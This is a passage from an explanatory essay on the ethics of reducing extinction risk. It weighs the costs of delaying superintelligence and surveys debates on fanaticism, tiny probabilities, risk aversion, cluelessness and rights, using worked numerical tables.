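A simpler calculation shows what has to be true for a delay to benefit people now alive. About 62 million people die each year. If safe AI would end all those deaths, a year's delay costs 62 million lives, so it must lower the risk of extinction by at least

**62 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.75 percentage points**

The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of those 62 million would have died anyway in an AI catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the figure is 0.68 points.

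Here a higher probability does strengthen the case for action. If the risk of extinction from AI is 20%, a year's delay has to remove only 3% of that risk to be worthwhile. If the risk is 5%, the delay has to remove 14% of it, and if the risk is 1%, about three-quarters. If the risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median estimate in 2022, no delay would be worthwhile, even one that made AI perfectly safe.

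The assumption that AI would end all deaths is very generous. New treatments need trials, factories and hospitals, and many people would still die before these were in place. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths in its first year and the delay postponed nothing else, the break-even would be 0.075 points. But a delay would also push back every later improvement, so for people who expect AI to end ageing eventually, the break-even would be closer to 0.75.

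Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI, but the expert panel's forecasts allow a crude guess. The panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is four percentage points higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. If slow progress means that the most powerful systems arrive ten years later, each year of delay removes about 0.4 points. That is less than the 0.75 points needed to offset the deaths during a year's delay if AI could end death, and the forecast includes disasters that most people would survive. On these figures, people now alive would lose from a delay if AI could end death, but would probably gain from it if AI brought only modest improvements in health.

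### What changes when future people count

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and Bostrom stresses in the introduction that a full answer would have to consider other factors too. Binder's model suggests that delaying superintelligence another year is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces the risk from AI by more than the other risks faced during that year. This rule works whether the concern is people now alive or humanity's long-term survival, but the other risks include cancer and old age in the first case and only other causes of extinction in the second, which total slightly under 0.08% a year on Ord's estimates.

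Suppose a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction from AI by 0.3 percentage points, and safe AI would end both ordinary deaths and all other risks of extinction. The table shows the expected lives gained and lost through the delay, with 10<sup>14</sup> future lives in the last column:

| Effect of the delay | People now alive | People now alive and future people |
|---|---|---|
| Safer AI | +25 million | +300 billion |
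| A year of ordinary deaths | −62 million | −62 million |
| A year of other extinction risks | −7 million | −80 billion |
| **Total** | **−44 million** | **+220 billion** |

A one-year delay would leave people alive today worse off on balance, but its expected benefits far exceed its harms once future people are counted. Later generations would also receive AI's benefits a year late, but that loss is negligible over a future of a million years. The result would change again if the delay reduced the risk by less than 0.08 percentage points.

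In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 30% to 91% if AI brings unlimited wealth and halves the death rate, but lowers it from 7% to 3% if AI brings only the wealth. The 91% figure arises because every later generation would live longer, and because the model compares AI now with no AI ever. If people can wait and launch a safer system later, those generations still get their longer lives. They would lose that benefit if a temporary delay became a permanent ban, so anyone who supports a pause for the sake of future people should also want a clear way to end it.

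## Should a small chance of averting an enormous loss decide what to do?

Many people object that a sensible person would not let a tiny probability of an enormous benefit decide what they do. Assessing this objection requires knowing which probability is tiny. A 5% chance of extinction is not tiny, since it is almost twice the chance of rolling a double six. But the chance that one donor's money prevents extinction can be. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, which means a $10,000 gift would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 10 billion.

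Intuition is a poor guide to small probabilities, even when the chance is as high as 1%. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites experiments in which many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than a risk-free one, and others would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. A government that dismissed a 1% risk of extinction because it felt negligible would be making the same mistake.

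### Voting, vaccination and seatbelts

People often act on very small probabilities without seeming unreasonable. A voter in a national election might have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, the vote has an expected value of $10,000. One person's vaccination rarely stops an outbreak, but vaccinating nearly everyone will probably prevent one.

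These comparisons support a donor's gift only if many similar gifts together would have a reasonable chance of success. If each gift did as much good as the last, a million gifts of $10,000 would lower the risk by one in 10,000. That would save an expected 830,000 people now alive, but the gifts would still be very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, whereas a mass vaccination campaign usually works. A government programme that cut the risk from 5% to 4% would have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing one, which is much closer to the odds for ordinary public safety measures.

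Greaves and MacAskill also compare long-shot giving with wearing a helmet or seatbelt. The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that seatbelts are sensible but denies that this justifies any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff. People wear seatbelts to reduce a risk that builds up over a lifetime. Someone who makes 50,000 journeys, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, has about a 5% chance of dying in one. A donor who gives $10,000 a year for 40 years still has only a 1 in 250 million chance of preventing the catastrophe.

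### Pascal's mugging

In a 2009 story called "Pascal's Mugging", Bostrom showed where acting on such chances might lead. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to use magic powers to repay him with an enormous number of happy days. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying, but the mugger can keep raising the offer until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

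*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* describes a similar offer. A stranger promises to create 10<sup>100</sup> happy lives, and the chance that the promise is true is 10<sup>−21</sup>. The expected gain is 10<sup>79</sup> lives, yet someone who accepted one such offer every second for 60 years would have a 99.9999999998% chance of never gaining anything.

Fanaticism means letting any probability of a large enough gain, however small, outweigh a guaranteed moderate gain. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan propose one way to refuse the mugger without giving up expected-value reasoning. Pascal can imagine countless other strange ways to win a vast reward, including some that require him to keep his wallet. If he has no more reason to believe in the mugger's magic than in these, the possibilities cancel out.

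This reply works well against a stranger's bare promise, but less well against AI safety research or the screening of DNA orders, because there is evidence about how those measures would reduce the dangers they address. A donor comes closer to Pascal's position when the case for a gift depends on the future population of the galaxy.

### The devil's trades

Saying that Pascal should keep his wallet is much easier than finding a general rule that lets him. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains why with another story. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving them ten years. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

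| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | About 1 in 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Every trade looks excellent, and every trade multiplies the expected years of life by 9.99. But anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The paradox has three steps:

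1. Each ticket is better than the one before it.
2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This property is called transitivity.
3. Therefore the last ticket is better than the first.

Accepting the conclusion means accepting fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Anyone who rejects it must reject one of the other two steps.

They call rejecting step 1 timidity. At some point in the chain, a timid person turns down a better payoff because its probability is very slightly lower, and would do so however large the payoff became. This makes sense if there is a limit to how good a life or a world can be, but such a limit has odd results. Suppose 10 billion happy years come extremely close to it. One coin toss offers 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads and an hour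 and one second of misery on tails. The timid person should choose the first toss, giving up a 50% chance of a vastly longer happy life to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

A limit on the value of the whole world has the stranger implication that ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value if distant galaxies already contained enough happy people to bring the world near that limit.

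Someone who rejects step 2 can prefer each new ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first ticket to the final one. A trader could then charge them a small fee for each exchange, sell them back the original ticket at the end, and start again.

Governments do not need to solve this paradox before acting on a risk of a few per cent. The paradox arises from following the chain down to tiny probabilities. A fanatical official and a timid one could both agree to pay a modest price to cut the risk of everyone's death from 5% to 4%.

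### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the paradox's conclusion. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, and even if the bednets would save a billion people. He finds this counterintuitive too, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

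One argument for his view concerns events that nobody can affect. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, gives a version that works with simple numbers. The choice on Earth is between one happy life for certain and a 1% chance of 101 happy lives. Meanwhile, a distant planet has a 1% chance of containing no happy lives, and a 0.99% chance of containing each number from 1 to 100. The gamble on Earth pays off only if the planet is empty. Adding the two places together gives these totals:

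| Happy lives in total | Probability with the safe choice | Probability with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble is better overall, because it turns a 0.01% chance of one life into a 0.01% chance of 101. If the planet is irrelevant to what people on Earth should do, the gamble must also be better without it. The same argument works for a one-in-a-billion chance with a prize of just over a billion lives, and for any smaller chance with a larger prize. Someone who rejects fanaticism must therefore either let their uncertainty about an unreachable planet affect their choices or deny that a better spread of outcomes is better.

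Wilkinson adds a version about the ancient Indus Valley. A person who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a gamble while unsure how well life went there, even though they know they would stop preferring it after learning the answer, whatever it was.

Fanaticism faces its main difficulty when a payoff could be infinite. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic should prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however remote, to any finite good. A fanatical government would have to close its hospitals if that made eternal bliss very slightly more likely. Kosonen also describes a result from Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) that the two principles behind the planet argument contradict each other once a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. Supporters can limit the principle about distant places to events that are independent of the choice on Earth, but they then have to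 justify the limit. Kosonen considers the debate unresolved.

The dispute matters a great deal to a donor who would choose a one-in-10-billion chance of saving 10<sup>24</sup> lives over saving two children from malaria, but much less to a government, which can justify many precautions by counting only the benefits to its present citizens.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his reasons is that people live only once, so they don't have time to take enough long shots for some to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this argument is more convincing for personal choices than for moral ones, since how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions.

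It is hard to say which probabilities to ignore. A 5% chance of extinction can be divided into 50 million detailed scenarios with a probability of one in a billion each, and ignoring every scenario would mean ignoring the whole 5%. Beckstead and Thomas suggest instead setting aside only the very best and very worst results, up to some small total probability such as 1 in 100,000. But then creating one life with a probability just above the threshold would be at least as good as creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives with a probability just below it. People also rarely know a probability well enough to tell which side of the threshold it is on. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the proposal leads either back to fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

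The proposal is also a weaker objection to longtermism than it appears. If extinction has a 5% probability, no sensible threshold would exclude it. The $10,000 gift lowers that probability to 4.99999999%, so dismissing the gift means ignoring tiny *differences* in probability as well as tiny probabilities. But 500 million such reductions would eliminate the whole 5% risk. Someone who considers each reduction worthless, regardless of the others, would have to say that eliminating the risk achieves nothing.

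Kosonen argues in a Global Priorities Institute working paper that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold could still lower expected-value estimates, because it would exclude the largest imagined populations if their chance of ever existing fell below that threshold. It would not affect a government that could cut a 5% risk by 0.1 percentage points, because that reduction is a one-in-1,000 chance of averting the loss, far above any threshold a person could safely live by.

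### Risk aversion

Expected-value reasoning treats a gamble and a certainty as equally good if they have the same average value. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that this is a mistake. He describes a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she will certainly see 49. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher average, 50, but choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable.

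Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows this choice. To value an option, one starts with the value of its worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability *p* of doing at least that well. For a cautious person the weight might be *p*<sup>2</sup>, so the gamble is worth 0.5<sup>2</sup> × 100 = 25 species, less than the certain 49.

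The same caution, applied to humanity's future, can reverse the case for preventing extinction. In an invented example, a project lowers the chance of extinction by 4 percentage points but raises the chance of a long future full of misery by 1 point.

| Future | Value | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | +100 | 20% | 23% |
| Extinction | 0 | 70% | 66% |
| Long and miserable | −100 | 10% | 11% |
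| **Expected value** | | **+10** | **+12** |
| **Risk-weighted value** | | **−15** | **−15.5** |

Without the project, the risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 100 + 0.2<sup>2</sup> × 100 = −15. A cautious total utilitarian would therefore reject the project, and would prefer certain, painless extinction, worth 0, to taking the chance. Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion with four possible futures. He adds that when a decision affects other people, morality requires us to consider their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to cautious ones. In the published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he is agnostic about what to conclude, since many readers will take the result as proof that one of the premises is wrong.

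The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If the happy future starts with a 60% chance and extinction with a 30% chance, the same project raises the risk-weighted value from 17 to 18.9. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, also point out that someone who fears a miserable future can work against dictatorship, war or factory farming instead. In the table, moving one percentage point from misery to happiness raises the risk-weighted value from −15 to about −12.8. Trying to bring about extinction might make misery more likely, because people would not stop having children voluntarily and the remaining methods are violent.

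They doubt that future people's attitudes to risk can settle the matter, because present choices affect who those people will be. Suppose a couple can have a cautious child now, whose life could go very well or very badly, or a bold child later, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. Either choice would be wrong by the standards of the child they have, since the cautious child would have wanted them to choose the safe life and the bold child would have wanted them to gamble.

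For a government concerned with people now alive, risk aversion usually strengthens the case for prevention, because everyone's death is the worst outcome being considered. With the same *p*<sup>2</sup> weighting, raising the chance of survival from 95% to 96% counts as a gain of 1.9 points instead of 1. Pettigrew's argument weakens the case for prevention only for those who value survival mainly for the sake of a vast future population that might be miserable. A donor may prefer bednets to avoid the risk of achieving nothing, but that is a concern about the donor's own record and doesn't make the world safer.

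### Cluelessness

An expected-value calculation also needs some idea of whether an action will do more good than harm. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Some unknown effects can be ignored because they cancel out. Helping a stranger across the road might change whom they meet, and so who is born centuries later, but there is no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a future saint. The problem is harder when there are specific reasons to expect both good and harm, and no way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, could change a country's population and politics for generations, in ways that may be good or bad.

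In such cases, the evidence may support only a range of probabilities. Take an AI safety project that could prevent an accident but might also speed up dangerous systems, like some of those in the last section. The most favourable reasonable estimate is that it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, and the least favourable is that it raises the risk by 0.01:

| Lives that count | Most favourable estimate | Least favourable estimate |
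|---|---|---|
| People now alive | +2.5 million | −830,000 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> future people | +30 billion | −10 billion |

The project has a range of expected values rather than a single one. Someone who always prepares for the least favourable estimate would reject it, while someone who acts only when every reasonable estimate agrees would find it neither required nor forbidden. Taking the middle of the range gives an expected gain of 830,000 lives among people now alive, but the estimate is a range because the evidence doesn't single out the middle. Counting more future people doesn't settle the question, because it multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible good.

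A range of estimates is much less troublesome if it lies entirely above zero. If better screening of DNA orders lowers the risk by between 0.001 and 0.01 percentage points, it saves between 83,000 and 830,000 people now alive in expectation, and a cheap programme is worthwhile at either end of the range.

Cluelessness is a serious problem for a donor whose case for giving depends on what happens over the next million years. Preventing extinction does have one clear long-run effect, that people go on existing, but whether that is good depends on how their lives go. A government can often avoid the problem by counting only effects in the next few decades. This doesn't always work, because a one-sided pause in AI development might have unclear effects even on people now alive.

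### Duties, rights and fairness

Counting only expected lives can seem to justify terrible acts. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves an expected eight people now alive, so by this count it would be better to kill one innocent person to achieve it. Most people think that person has a right not to be killed, even if killing them would save more lives in expectation. Such rights limit a government's methods even when the danger is 5% or more. They rule out deadly experiments on unwilling people, but not inspecting laboratories, stockpiling masks or funding research.

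Rights can also strengthen the case for prevention. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh discuss a lead hiker who wants to keep climbing through bad weather for the view, while roped to companions who have not agreed to the danger. They think a duty not to impose significant risks of harm without consent would explain why the hiker should turn back, though they do not claim that this duty exists. If it does, a company that exposed everyone to a 1% chance of death from AI without their consent would wrong them even if the expected economic benefits exceeded the expected harm.

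Fairness affects who should bear the burden of prevention. If a pause in AI development delayed a medical treatment, the patients who lost most would have a claim to compensation or other help. A government may also owe reparations to people it has wronged, and some philosophers think that such debts come before any duty to benefit the far future. These debts could limit how much a government spends on prevention, but they are not a reason to ignore a danger that also threatens the people it has wronged.

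A private donor also faces the question of whether tiny benefits to many people can outweigh a great benefit to one. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $4,000 spent on AI safety lowers each living person's risk of death by 1 in 25 billion, while the same money could save a child from malaria. Someone who compares claims one person at a time will think the child's is far stronger. Shulman and Thornley's programme is different because it would substantially benefit every person who pays, lowering each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 for roughly $1,200 each.

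Many people also think they may keep some of their money and time for themselves, even if giving them away would do more good. Thorstad warns that objections based on rights, personal freedom or prior duties are hard to defend for anyone who accepts the largest estimates of what prevention achieves. Putting a debt to living people ahead of saving a future life is reasonable if saving that life costs $12,000, but much harder to justify if it costs 14 cents.
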